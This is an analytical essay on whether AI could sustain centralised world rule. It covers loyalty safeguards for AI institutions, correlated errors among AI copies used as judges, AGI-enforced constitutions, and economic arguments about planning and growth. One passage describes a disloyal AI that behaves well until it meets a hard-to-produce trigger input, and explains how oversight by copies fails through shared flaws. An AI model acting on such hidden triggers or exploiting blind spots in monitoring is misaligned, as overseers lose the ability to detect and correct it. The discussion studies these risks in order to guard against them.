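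Because AIs are software, an institution could guard against disloyalty and drift in ways that no human employer can. It could reset an AI to a tested state after each task, put copies through simulated crises to see whether any betrayed it, and inspect their internal computations for signs of disloyalty. In jobs that need long experience, such as research, copies that had spent much less time on the subject, and so had less chance to drift, would have to approve every new design. For an important decision, the institution could start several fresh copies of the original judge, give them the evidence in different orders, let them discuss it, and take a majority vote. If they still disagreed, it could choose a safe but second-best option and keep its AIs away from the question in future. At the extreme, it could halt all philosophical and technological progress.

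The design does much more to address disloyal agents than dispersed knowledge, and these remedies for disloyalty sacrifice some of what the AI systems have learned. A tax-collecting AI whose memory is erased each night would forget which barn has a false wall. It could leave notes for the next day's copy, but reading them might also change that copy's goals. Finnveden and colleagues recognise that an institution could not constantly reset every system and still act competently. They also note that an institution that stopped technological progress might never learn how to leave the Earth before the Sun made it uninhabitable.

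Formation Research proposes restarts as a way to end a harmful lock-in, because a restarted AI would be mismatched with the current world, giving others a chance to intervene. Whether a restart weakened or strengthened the institution would depend on who controlled the restart and whether other copies of the AI kept working in the meantime.

### Suppressing rivals

With enough loyal AI systems, the institution could assign one to watch each person. Finnveden and colleagues estimate that renting computing power probably comparable to a human brain cost about $10 an hour in 2022. At that price, watching eight billion people around the clock would cost about $700 trillion a year, roughly seven times the world's economic output. But the price of computing has fallen 6- to 300-fold each decade. Another decade of such progress would reduce the cost to between $2 trillion and $120 trillion a year.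 AGI might cut prices further and make the world much richer.

Less surveillance would probably be enough, since the institution would mainly need to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival of similar strength, or leaving for unclaimed parts of space. Finnveden and colleagues are most uncertain about cybersecurity, because a single hack might do more damage if power is centralised.

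They say much less about day-to-day administration. They point to China, which already governs nearly a fifth of the world's population, and see no fundamental barrier to governing all of it. The example shows that one government can rule that many people, but not that it knows what is happening in its provinces.

### Flaws that every copy shares

Majority voting works extremely well against independent errors. Suppose that nine copies of a judge each have a 1 percent chance of getting a decision wrong, and that their errors are independent. The majority is wrong only if at least five of them err. There are 126 ways to choose five copies out of nine, so the probability is about

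126 × 0.01⁵ × 0.99⁴ ≈ 0.000000012,

or 1.2 in 100 million. The cases where six or more err add almost nothing.

Now suppose there is also a 0.1 percent chance that the decision triggers a flaw that all nine copies share, such as a gap in their training or a misleading argument that convinces them all. The majority is then wrong about once in 1,000 decisions, some 80,000 times as often as without the shared flaw. Adding copies would not help, because even ninety-nine copies would all fail on the same question. Across 1,000 such decisions, the institution would have a 63 percent chance of getting at least one wrong.

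The main objection to the design is that nearly all its safeguards rely on copies, which can share flaws. Error correction preserves any flaw in the original mind, and a reset restores it. Copies that test or supervise other copies may have the same blind spot.

Present-day language models share many of their errors, even when different companies make them. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither. Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people, and estimated how many independent votes the panel was worth with the formula

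n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ),

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the panel was worth 2.18 independent votes. As k grows, n approaches 1/φ, so even a huge panel with the same correlation would be worth only about 2.6. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. When the nine agreed unanimously, they were right 90.9 percent of the time, compared with the 99.99 percent that independence would predict.

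Similar problems arise when models interpret rules. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model. Better models may not solve this, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more closely correlated among more accurate models, and among models with the same developer or architecture. Copies of one AI would have the same accuracy, developer and architecture.

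An institution could require more than a bare majority before taking drastic action. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) shows that the best threshold depends partly on how errors are correlated, but that some risk remains however large the committee if the correlation is positive. In the example of the nine copies, even a unanimity rule would not stop a flaw that they all shared.

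These experiments give good reason to distrust agreement among similar AIs, but they measured mistakes about sentences and laws, not changes of loyalty, so they don't show how often every copy in a future institution would share a dangerous flaw. Finnveden and colleagues recommend majority votes only against drift that is effectively random, and rely on testing and inspection to catch systematic flaws. They acknowledge that testing could miss a disloyal AI that behaved well until it saw an input that is hard to produce but easy to recognise, such as the factors of an enormous number. They suggest putting an AI under supervision whenever such an input appears.

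The institution could also use AIs of several unrelated designs, which would be less likely to fail together. But their goals might differ slightly, and the institution would need a way to settle their disputes. The more independent the AIs were of one another, the more the institution would face the coordination problems that using identical copies was supposed to remove.

### An AGI-enforced constitution

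The philosopher William MacAskill applies the design to law in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). He imagines a country, company or alliance that dominates the world and wants its constitution to last indefinitely. It trains an AGI to understand the constitution and aim to enforce it. It then either lets the AGI run the country, or builds all military and police robots to obey the constitution and consult the AGI when the meaning is unclear. The robots also stop anyone from building robots with other loyalties. The dominant power stores copies of the AGI in several places, and periodically reloads the original to check whether later versions have drifted. MacAskill compares this to asking the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton what the United States Constitution means, instead of leaving it to the Supreme Court.

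People whose minds are stored to interpret a constitution may disagree with each other or later change their positions. In 1791, Madison argued that the Constitution did not allow Congress to create a national bank, and Hamilton argued that it did. As president in 1816, Madison signed a law creating one. An institution that consulted both men's stored minds would have needed a way to break the tie, and one that had stored Madison's mind in 1791 would have missed his later willingness to accept a bank. Whoever chose which minds to store, and when, would have had great influence over what the Constitution meant.

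If robots reliably punished every violation, each citizen would have a reason to obey whatever the others did, so laws would depend less on what people expect of one another. MacAskill also describes how a dictator could create subjects who sincerely endorsed the regime, since most future beings will probably be AIs whose makers can choose their preferences. This would be an exception to the premise that rulers cannot produce acceptance at will, but only for subjects the ruler had designed.

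The ruler would not need all this technology at the start. MacAskill describes a government that can secure its power for ten years, uses those years to secure the next twenty, and then uses those twenty to secure forty more. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Like an AI that still needs human suppliers, such a government would be most vulnerable early on.

### Binding agreements between rivals

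Rival states find it hard to make believable promises because no court has authority over them. MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that AI could help. Two countries could build automated armies that obey a treaty and let each other verify that the armies do so, or they could set up a "treaty bot" to enforce it. The agreement could persist even if both countries came to regret it. One country could also bind itself alone, for example by committing to retaliate against an attack with weapons of mass destruction even if retaliating would harm it.

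An enforceable agreement to share resources could benefit both sides enormously. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) describes a case in which the United States and China each have an even chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage. The winner would control 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1, or they could agree to take 5,000 each. Suppose each country values every tenfold increase in its resources equally. The gamble is then worth as much to it as a guaranteed √(10,000 × 1) = 100 units, and the deal gives it fifty times that. But the expected gain from a deal shrinks as it becomes clearer who will win, so the countries would have to agree early, when nobody had much experience with the technology for enforcing it.

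A deal between the two countries is hard to enforce because the side that pulls ahead can gain by breaking it. They could grow at the same pace and retaliate against small violations, but this works only if each can see what the other is building, and a decisive weapon might be easy to hide. Each could install an AI that would damage its own side if it cheated, but the other side would need to confirm that the AI would do so. They could also build a joint army controlled by AI systems that enforce the agreement. If humans commanded this army, control of it would be the greatest prize in politics. Forethought suggests that the motives of jointly designed AI could in principle be tamper-proof and easy to verify. It is "more hopeful than not" that a deal could work, but concedes that leaders might find the mechanisms too strange or untested.

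If verification worked, two rivals could create a singleton by treaty, since an army able to overrule both would be the highest authority in the world. A singleton that already ruled would find it harder to make believable promises to its subjects than rival states would to each other. Rival states have engineers who can inspect each other's machines and armies in case they find cheating, while a farmer whom the ruler has promised to tax at only a tenth has neither. An AI tax collector that could not take more would make the promise believable only if the farmer trusted whoever had checked the software and knew that the ruler could not replace it after the harvest.

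### Whether such rule could be legitimate

An institution might have no right to rule even if it kept all its promises. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, considers whether authority can be legitimate when those who govern are far more capable than those they govern. The test case is a superintelligent system much more modest than a singleton, with one limited task, such as checking that countries comply with a treaty. Human institutions can suspend or dissolve it, and must renew its mandate periodically. Rost also assumes that the system at least tries to do its job. It still fails on four of the six dimensions on which Rost assesses it, for reasons that would persist however people built it.

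| Dimension | What it requires | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Citizens can assess the reasons for its decisions | Fails; a solution needs new political theory |
| Accountability | Overseers can examine, question and punish it | Depends on technical progress |
| Corrigibility | People can correct it or shut it down | Depends on technical progress |
| Non-domination | People can effectively contest its power | Fails; a solution needs new political theory |
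| Subsidiarity | It does only what lower levels of government cannot | Fails; better design might help |
| Institutional resilience | Society can cope if it breaks down | Fails; better design might help |

The system fails on subsidiarity because legislatures would be tempted to keep handing it tasks that it did better. It fails on resilience because everyone would depend on a single system, though several systems that checked one another might fix this. Non-domination is harder to achieve. The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that people are unfree if someone has uncontrolled power to interfere with them, even if that power is never used. A superintelligence that people could not control would therefore dominate them even if it treated them well.

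Rost also argues that checks which normally work separately would fail together. If a central bank explains its decisions badly, legislators can still question its governor and appoint someone else. But transparency, questioning and dismissal all require overseers who can judge how well the bank is doing. If overseers cannot judge a superintelligence, all three checks fail at once.

The result depends heavily on the framework. Rost takes the six dimensions largely from democratic and republican theory, which already requires that citizens can understand and contest power, so an authority whose reasoning nobody can follow could hardly pass. Rost replies that the framework gives varied results for existing institutions, with central banks largely satisfying accountability, for instance, and software that assesses criminals before sentencing partly failing on legitimacy. This shows that the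 framework can distinguish between human institutions, but not that any vastly superior governor could satisfy it. The standard is also strict, because a proposal that fails on one dimension is inadequate, although Rost concedes that existing institutions do not perfectly satisfy all six.

A superintelligence might do better under other standards of legitimacy. The philosopher Joseph Raz held that an authority is legitimate if following its directives helps people do what they already have reason to do. By that standard, people could judge a superintelligence by its record, as patients judge a doctor whose reasoning they cannot follow. Rost considers this the most promising defence but warns that the system could shape the measures people use to judge it. Rost also distinguishes reasoning that people lack the tools to read from reasoning that no human could follow. If better tools made a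 superintelligence's reasons understandable, its lack of legitimacy would become a technical problem.

An institution can function without being legitimate. The one that Finnveden and colleagues describe would not need its subjects' labour or consent, so a verdict like Rost's would not stop it once it was running. Such a verdict might matter more at the founding, because if the institution gained dominance by agreement, governments would first have to hand their armies to an authority they might never be able to question or remove.

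## Economic theory of central direction and dispersed knowledge

The designs for AI-run institutions deal mainly with disloyalty and leave open how the centre would learn what people on the spot know. A ruler whose staff never took bribes would still have to find out which fields hail had flattened. Economists have argued about this problem since the 1920s, when the question was whether a socialist government could plan an economy. If planning fails because of how knowledge is spread among people, a new ruler would face the same difficulty however it came to power. AI might remove the difficulty if the cause was instead that planners lacked good enough machines.

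### Hayek on knowledge and Simon on processing

In 1920 the economist Ludwig von Mises argued that a socialist economy could not allocate resources efficiently, because without private owners there would be no market prices for machines and other capital goods. Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner later replied that a planning board could set the prices itself. Hayek answered them in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) by asking how the board would get its information.

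Hayek argues that no single mind knows every resource, every technique and everyone's preferences. If one did, finding the best use of resources would be a matter of pure logic. Experts can collect scientific knowledge, but much useful knowledge concerns what he calls "the particular circumstances of time and place". His examples include a machine that stands idle part of the time and a shipper who makes a living by filling the empty holds of tramp steamers. Such facts change constantly, and a factory keeps running because its manager finds another supplier when one fails to deliver. Statistics would not help a central planning board much, because they lump together things that differ in place and quality, such as timber in a town that needs it and timber in a town that doesn't.

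Hayek concluded that the "man on the spot" has to make the decisions, but that person also needs some information about the rest of the economy, which prices provide. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and thousands of people use less tin or switch to substitutes, though hardly any of them know about the mine. Hayek thought that even a single mind with complete information would need something like prices, because it could not rework the whole plan after every small change. It would instead attach a number to each scarce resource and adjust these numbers one by one. An AI that abolished markets might therefore have to keep prices for its own calculations.

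In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Herbert Simon proposed replacing the perfectly rational "economic man" with a decision-maker whose choices fit the information and computing capacity that people actually have. More sensors might ease Hayek's problem of gathering information but worsen Simon's problem of processing it, because the planner would have more reports to work through.

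Planners have long hoped that computers would help them run an economy. According to the Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning*, Victor Glushkov proposed a nationwide computer network to the Soviet authorities in 1962, and Lange came to describe the market as "a computing device of the pre-electronic age". The Soviet government objected to the cost and never built the network, so the proposal doesn't show whether such a system could have worked.

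The claim that central planning is impossible in principle is hard to defend. Martinelli (2024), in *An Agent-Based Approach to the Limits of Economic Planning*, suggests that neither Mises nor Hayek gave a conclusive argument for it. Hayek called it "just conceptually possible" that a single mind with all the information could find the solution the market finds. His argument against planning depends on what people can write down and transmit, which can change. The economist Daron Acemoglu (2023) thinks AI may have changed it, even if Hayek was right about decentralisation.

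### A model of headquarters and local managers

*AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) puts both arguments into a model of ownership. A café chain, for example, might have a headquarters and two managers, each running one café. They first agree on whether headquarters or the managers will own the cafés. Everyone then puts in effort that no contract can specify in advance, such as a manager learning what her neighbourhood likes to eat. Finally, they bargain over the profits. A manager who owns her café can threaten to run it alone, which gets her a larger share, and she works harder because she expects that share.

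The model divides the profits by the Shapley value, which gives each party the average of what it adds over every order in which the parties could join. The three parties, headquarters and two managers, can join in six orders. A manager joins last in two of them and completes the chain. In one, she joins after headquarters but before the other manager. In the remaining three, she joins before headquarters and adds only what she could earn alone, because the two managers cannot do business together without headquarters. The weights on these cases are therefore 1/3, 1/6 and 1/2.

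Let v be the value that a little extra effort by the manager creates when she works with headquarters and only her own café is available. The same effort is worth λv when headquarters directs both cafés together, for example by sharing deliveries between them, where λ ≥ 1 is the coordination multiplier. Local autonomy α, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of v that she could produce alone in a café she owned.

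If headquarters owns both cafés, it can use the second even before the other manager joins, so her effort is worth λv in the case with weight 1/6. But she has nothing to fall back on. If she owns her café, her effort is worth only v in that case, but she gains a fallback worth αv, with weight 1/2. The case in which everyone joins is the same under both arrangements and drops out. Central ownership gives her the stronger incentive if

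λ/6 > 1/6 + α/2, or λ > 1 + 3α.

Headquarters also works harder when it owns the cafés, so this condition is enough to make central ownership more productive. Central ownership can still be more productive when the condition fails, if headquarters' effort matters enough. With α = 0.3, λ has to exceed 1.9, which means coordination must nearly double the value of the manager's effort.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig then suppose that a café is useless without its manager's knowledge of the neighbourhood, which she cannot pass on. Headquarters gains nothing from owning the second café while that café's manager is absent, so λ disappears from the comparison. The manager's incentive is v/6 under central ownership and v/6 + αv/2 under her own, while headquarters' incentive is the same either way. Local ownership is therefore better no matter how valuable coordination would have been, which is Hayek's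 conclusion.

AI could reverse this by making the knowledge transferable. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig point to software that reads scanned records, systems that learn a skilled worker's habits from transcripts or sensors, and models that find patterns no person could list, as in fraud detection. A shopkeeper might once have known better than a distant executive which customer was loyal to peppermint ice cream, but Walmart's analysts can now look for such habits in detailed sales data. Once headquarters can acquire the knowledge along with the café, the condition λ > 1 + 3α applies again.

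### How much the centre can process

Simon's limit matters when the chain has N cafés and headquarters can process information about only K of them each time it makes a decision. Only those K benefit from coordination. The weight on working with headquarters becomes (N − 1)/(2(N + 1)). The weight on the fallback stays at 1/2, because headquarters is still equally likely to join before or after any given manager. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig assume identical managers and add up their incentives. Central ownership is better if

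λK(N − 1)/(2(N + 1)) > N[(N − 1)/(2(N + 1)) + α/2].

Dividing both sides by K(N − 1)/(2(N + 1)) gives

λ > (N/K)(1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

For a chain of 100 cafés, λ has to exceed the following values:

| Cafés that headquarters can process (K) | Threshold if α = 0.3 | Threshold if α = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13.1 | 19.2 |
| 50 | 2.6 | 3.8 |
| 100 | 1.3 | 1.9 |

With α = 0.3, a headquarters that can handle only ten of the hundred cafés meets the condition for owning them all if coordination makes effort about thirteen times as valuable. If it can handle all hundred, coordination needs to make effort only about 30 percent more valuable. The threshold depends mainly on the share of assets that the centre can process, so K would have to grow with the economy to keep the threshold from rising. A headquarters that could process 100 cafés out of 1,000 would again face a threshold of about 13.

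These numbers illustrate only the direction of the effect, since Brynjolfsson and Hitzig do not estimate λ, α or K for any real firm. The formula also favours the centre when it is extended from two cafés to many, because it still treats a manager who joins midway as if she were alone with headquarters. With a hundred cafés, she would usually find dozens of other managers there too, and they could coordinate with her through headquarters even if each owned a café. The formula may therefore greatly understate what local owners could achieve.

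The model also assumes that managers want a share of the profits. If headquarters replaced the manager with the kind of loyal AI that Finnveden and colleagues describe, the AI would work just as hard whoever owned the café, so the model would give no reason for local ownership. Hayek's original argument would still apply, because it concerns who knows enough to decide, whatever their motives.

### Early evidence of centralisation

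Brynjolfsson and Hitzig find signs of centralisation well before modern AI. In the 1980s, Mrs. Fields Cookies used software at headquarters to tell each shop when to mix dough, which varieties to promote, when to call in extra staff and when to hand out free samples. "We have removed the decision-making process from the store level," said its co-founder, Debbi Fields. Walmart began linking its stores to headquarters by satellite in 1987. By 1991 a system generated each store's orders automatically, and central managers rather than store managers decided what each store would stock.

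Large retailers also gained market share. Between 1977 and 2007, single-shop businesses' share of American retail sales and employment fell from about half to a third. A measure of the market share of the four largest retail firms rose from under 15 percent in the 1970s to over 40 percent. Across the private sector, similar measures have risen by 5 to 8 percentage points since the late 1990s. Firms that invest heavily in information technology have tended to grow, more in sales than in staff.

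This evidence fits the model but is only suggestive. Most of it concerns databases and satellite links, which could not capture a manager's unwritten knowledge. Market concentration also differs from central decision-making, because a giant firm can let its managers run their shops as they like. Chains had other advantages over small shops, such as buying in bulk, and successful firms may have more money to spend on computers. A cookie business is also unusually easy to direct from a distance. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig acknowledge that researchers still have to test whether firms centralise their decisions after adopting AI.

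They also mention Project Vend, in which Anthropic let a language model make every key decision for a small shop. The model made some very bad choices, and the shop made no profit. That was in 2025, so the result is a poor guide to what current models could do.

### Knowledge that moves outward

In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a published discussion of the model, the economist Avi Goldfarb objects that headquarters also has unwritten knowledge. A franchise's head office knows a great deal about marketing and supply chains, while a manual already covers many local decisions. If AI can carry knowledge from a café to head office, it can also carry knowledge the other way. A restaurant owner with a good enough AI could forecast demand and manage stock as well as a large chain does. Goldfarb cites an experiment in which individuals with AI did as well in an innovation challenge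 as teams without it.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that knowledge can flow outward, but think the gains from coordination would still favour the centre when decisions depend heavily on one another. In their formula, Goldfarb's owner has a higher α. This makes little difference if headquarters can process everything. For a hundred cafés, going from no autonomy to complete autonomy raises the threshold only from 1 to about 2. The outward flow of knowledge would matter much more if it also helped independent owners coordinate.

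It would also have to reach many people. Goldfarb expects AI to spread quickly, because ChatGPT gained 100 million users within two months and 40 percent of American adults under 65 were using generative AI by late 2024. But these people did not control the models they used. A company that kept its best system to itself would have an advantage that its customers could not buy.

Goldfarb also points to Amazon's marketplace and Shopify, which give small sellers logistics and payments while leaving business decisions to them. This is decentralised in one sense, but Amazon still sets the terms for selling there. Bostrom's definition requires a singleton to control only the main features of its domain, so it could run the platform and let its subjects choose what to sell.

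### Knowledge that markets create

The blogger DBx (2026) quotes a newspaper report in which the AI company Thinking Machines cites Hayek against centralised intelligence, arguing that productive knowledge is local, fleeting and privately held. DBx adds that AI can no more replace markets than an abacus can. The comparison understates what AI can do, since an abacus cannot monitor a shop's sales or talk to its customers. But even if a machine could do both, some of the knowledge it needed might not exist yet.

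Hayek's followers argue that competition creates this knowledge. Nobody knows whether a new product will sell until someone risks money on it. The Cosmos Institute gives the example of the Walkman. Sony's co-founder Akio Morita launched it in 1979, although the company's market research had found no demand for a tape player that could not record. The product itself created some of the demand, so a planner with perfect records of people's earlier preferences would have missed that demand.

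Morita's success supports this argument less than it seems to. He was near the top of a hierarchy and overruled the rest of his company. The market only tested his idea, by letting people choose whether to buy the machine. A central AI could run such tests too, perhaps by selling a hundred gadgets in a hundred towns. Replacing the independence of the people who decide what to test would be harder. If Sony had turned Morita down, a rival could have made something similar, but if a single AI controlled every factory and rejected an idea, nobody else could try it. Copies of the AI would probably reject it for the same reason.

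The Cosmos Institute also doubts that AI could acquire some kinds of human judgement. Its example is a bank manager who senses that something is wrong with a borrower from his posture, the rhythm of his speech and her memory of earlier meetings, but could not list all the cues. Whoever trains an AI to do her job has to choose what to record, and may leave out the cues she was noticing. The institute concedes that self-driving cars have learned a skill long thought to be beyond formal instruction, but argues that driving is much simpler than interpreting people. The greater difficulty of interpreting people may not put it beyond AI, however. An AI that met thousands of borrowers and learned which ones repaid might pick up cues that nobody had labelled, and the bank could compare its record with the manager's.

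Prediction may be harder to improve. According to The Regulatory Review's *Taking AI Ignorance Seriously* (2025), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that AI is unlikely to predict accurately what happens in complex systems, whose parts influence one another. An economy is such a system, and people also change their behaviour in response to a central plan. But a planner who could revise the plan every hour would need much less foresight than one who had to fix it for five years.

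People may also conceal what they know. Zou (2025), in *AI, Central Planning, and Hayek's Knowledge Problem*, lists truthful reporting and the gaming of targets as serious problems for comprehensive AI planning. A farmer might hide grain from the tax collector behind a false wall in the barn, and subjects have often misled their rulers. A sensor might find the grain, but people also put less effort into acquiring knowledge that someone will take from them. If the café manager expects headquarters to record everything she learns and then dismiss her, she has little reason to learn it. Zou concludes that AI planning works best inside firms and governments that are themselves part of a competitive market.

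### Delay, unforeseen events and law

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect some decisions to stay local even if AI makes all of them. Because signals cannot travel faster than light, a rover on Mars cannot wait for instructions from Earth before avoiding a rock. A drone in combat may have to react within milliseconds. Contracts between AI systems would also be incomplete, because nobody can list every situation in advance and machines that act quickly create new ones. Local systems may therefore need authority to deal with whatever the contract left out. Law can also limit central control by AI. Competition authorities can block mergers, privacy rules can stop firms from pooling data, and licensing rules can require a human doctor or pilot.

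These limits would affect a singleton very differently from a firm. A singleton could repeal the laws but couldn't avoid the delay imposed by the speed of light, though on Earth that delay would matter mainly in fighting and other very fast activities. It might do without contracts by giving local posts to loyal AIs, but those AIs would still have to use their own judgment when something unexpected happened.

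Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also list things people did better than machines in 2025, such as folding laundry and recognising rare medical conditions. They expect these advantages to shrink, and rely less on them in arguing for decentralisation.

### AI agents and the cost of using markets

AI might also make central direction less necessary. In 1937, the economist Ronald Coase argued that firms exist because using markets is costly. Finding a supplier, agreeing on a price, writing a contract and checking that the supplier keeps to it all take time, so it is often cheaper to hire someone and give them orders. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) argue that AI agents could do this work at very low cost, and they expect large shifts in what firms make and what they buy. If AI makes buying cheaper but not managing employees, firms should buy more from suppliers and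 direct less of the work themselves.

An agent can bargain with many sellers at once, and it does not get tired or value its time. Shahidi and colleagues imagine one that starts negotiating in January 2026 for a holiday rental in summer 2027. Agents could also make better markets practical. In 1962, David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published a method for matching the two sides of a market using their rankings of each other. The matches are stable, meaning that no worker and employer would both prefer each other to the partners they got. Few people could rank thousands of jobs, but an agent that knew their tastes could do it for them. A central computer would still have to work out the matches, though nobody at the centre would choose what people wanted.

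Easier bargaining between local units weakens one of the arguments for a headquarters. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig observe that n local units need n(n − 1) links to coordinate directly but only n links to a centre. For a hundred cafés, that is 9,900 links against 100. Managers could hardly make 9,900 telephone calls every time they needed to coordinate, but software could easily exchange that many messages. If the cafés' software agents could arrange deliveries among themselves, the owners would benefit from coordination without giving up their cafés.

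AI would also make orders easier to give and check, so Coase's argument does not settle whether markets or hierarchies would gain more. Shahidi and colleagues describe problems that low transaction costs could cause. Agents might overwhelm employers with job applications, and sellers might disguise their prices to prevent comparison. They note that many economists expected the internet to eliminate price differences between sellers, which largely did not happen. They explicitly exclude superintelligence, so their argument covers only markets in which no participant is far more capable than the rest.

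Who owns the agents could matter more than how many there are. Shahidi and colleagues distinguish agents that users bring themselves from "bowling-shoe" agents that a platform lends out and that may steer people toward whatever suits the platform. To serve someone well, an agent must learn what that person wants, which Hayek thought only the individual knew. An actor that controlled everyone's agents would also have this knowledge, and could watch and steer a market that looked entirely decentralised to the people in it.

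### AI as a social technology

Markets, bureaucracies and AI models are social technologies that coordinate large numbers of people by reducing a complicated world to something simple enough to handle. A market reduces the closing of a tin mine to a change in the price of tin, a tax office reduces a farm to its acreage, and a language model reduces an enormous body of text to statistical patterns. All of them lose information, so replacing a tax office with an AI would change which facts are lost without ensuring that none are. Statistical models that work well on average often do worse on unusual cases, which the person on the spot might have noticed.

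The choice of what to simplify also affects who gains. Grain traders in nineteenth-century Chicago sorted wheat into a few broad grades so that buyers would not have to inspect every load. Grain elevator owners could then mix good wheat with poorer wheat until the mixture barely qualified for the better grade. They kept the extra money, and farmers struggled to explain how the owners were using a technical-looking system to cheat them.

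A ruler with more information would still not know what to aim for. During the Second World War, officials at the American War Production Board had to weigh military needs against civilian ones, and they could not settle by calculation how much of one was worth how much of the other. Hayek thought that only individuals know how much their various aims matter to them. This is a serious problem for a ruler trying to satisfy its subjects, but a much smaller one for an AI with a simple goal of its own. An AI whose only goal was to build as many power stations as possible would have to know about steel, cement and building sites, but not about people's tastes.

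### From a firm to a world order

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig explain when central ownership would be more productive, but productivity does not determine who rules. In their model, headquarters and managers together choose the arrangement that creates the most value, whereas a conqueror would not ask for the managers' agreement. An inefficient ruler can also last a long time. Competition may drive a badly run firm out of business, but the Soviet Union planned its economy for about sixty years despite having richer rivals, and a singleton would have no rivals.

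Firms also plan inside a market economy. Walmart can decide centrally what each shop should stock, but it learns what a lorry costs from a market where other firms also buy them, and it can find another supplier if one goes bankrupt. Hayek remarked that even a highly mechanised factory depends on its surroundings for roof tiles, stationery and many other things it cannot make itself. A firm that owned the whole economy would have no outside prices or suppliers. It might calculate its own measures of scarcity, but the success of large retailers does not show that it could. Goldfarb, who finds the model useful for studying organisations, also doubts that it extends to command economies and socialism.

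An AI ruler could, however, direct the army, the power grid and the chip factories centrally and leave businesses such as cafés to people who know their neighbourhoods. The rest of the economy would then serve the AI's purposes less well because of the limits on what it could know and process, but those limits would not necessarily threaten its rule.

Efficiency matters more for a company that does not yet rule anything. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig suggest that a firm made larger by AI could turn its wealth and its control of search results into political power. How much power it gained would depend partly on how fast it grew relative to its rivals, which a model of a single café chain leaves out.

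## Growth models and simulations of economic dominance

In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson argues that AI could make a country's economic lead widen by itself until that country produced more than 99 percent of world output. It would then have a decisive strategic advantage without having attacked anyone. By comparison, a country that grew one percentage point faster than the others would need centuries to dwarf them. Davidson calls the argument speculative and sets aside whether other countries would use force to stop the leader.

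### How a lead could widen by itself

In recent history, countries have doubled their output about every 30 years. If two economies both grow at that rate, and one is eight times as large as the other today, it will still be eight times as large in a century. AGI could change this by letting a country use its output to build AI systems and robots that serve as workers. These workers would produce more output, which would pay for still more workers, so growth would speed up as the economy expanded. Davidson notes that most economists do not expect AGI to accelerate growth significantly.

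The argument uses the equation

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t),

where Y₀ is a country's starting output, t is the time in years, and k sets how strongly growth responds to size. At any moment the economy grows at a rate of k times its current output, so larger economies grow faster. Suppose that world output starts at 100 units, the leader has 60 of them, and k is 0.001 per year for each unit. The leader at first grows by 6 percent a year and the rest of the world by 4 percent. After 15 years, the leader produces 60/(1 − 0.9) = 600 units and the rest of the world 40/(1 − 0.6) = 100.

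| Years | Leader's output | Rest of the world | Leader's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 10 | 150 | 67 | 69% |
| 15 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 16.5 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

The leader gains only nine percentage points in the first ten years and most of the rest in the last few years. Soon after that, its output becomes infinite under the formula, so the formula can hold only until growth meets some physical limit. If that limit came early, the leader might never get far ahead. Davidson estimates that output would have to double every couple of years for one country to end up with nearly everything, and thinks output may eventually be able to double within weeks.

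### Trade, supply chains and copying

The equation treats each economy as self-contained, but countries that trade with one another grow more like a single economy. The United States produces about 25 percent of world output. If it stopped trading while the other countries kept trading with one another, they would outgrow it. A leader therefore needs to start with more than half of world output to outgrow the rest.

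Davidson thinks AI could lift the United States past half of world output. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and a similar rise would take the American share to about 70 percent. This estimate makes sense only if the eightfold rise applies to the ratio of American output to everyone else's, which would go from 1:3 to 8:3, since a 25 percent share cannot rise eightfold. Britain also started from a much smaller share, so its rise is weak evidence that any country can pass half. Passing half would be easier through an alliance, since the United States and its allies together already produce more than that.

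No country makes everything it needs, however. Making advanced chips takes work in several countries and machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. Davidson replies that if a sudden end to trade cut every country's output to a third, a leader with more than half of world output would still have more than half. The leader could also withdraw from trade gradually, or threaten to withdraw to get better terms. A few weeks of slower growth might seem minor if output was doubling every year. But Davidson's first point assumes that every country would lose the same share of its output. If a leader with 60 of the world's 100 units of output lost two thirds and the rest of the world lost only half, both would be left with 20.

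Davidson finds technological diffusion the hardest objection to answer. A leader has to invent new technology, whereas followers can copy it, as Japan and China did in the twentieth century when they grew much faster than the United States. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model partly by copying American training methods. Other countries can train their models on the answers of any AI that a company sells access to, and can take apart any robot they manage to buy.

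The leader's own companies would also spread its technology. American AI would be most valuable when combined with workers, factories and raw materials, most of which are in other countries. In Davidson's example, American AI systems tell German workers how to make better robots with German machines, and those robots can then build more robots in Germany. American companies would compete for such deals, and to stop the spread the government would have to forbid deals that made the country richer.

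Copying also takes time. If the leader's technology improved a hundred times as fast as technology does today, and followers copied at the speed of human engineers, each copy would be obsolete before it was finished. The delay would matter much less if followers had AI nearly as good as the leader's, so diffusion depends heavily on how soon they get comparable systems and whether the leader sells them its own.

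Current American policy mostly conflicts with the isolation that the argument requires. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) compares AI to the industrial revolution, which left some economies far behind others, but describes a plan for global dominance through technology exports. Davidson thinks the United States and its allies would more likely extend existing controls on AI chips in order to outgrow authoritarian countries.

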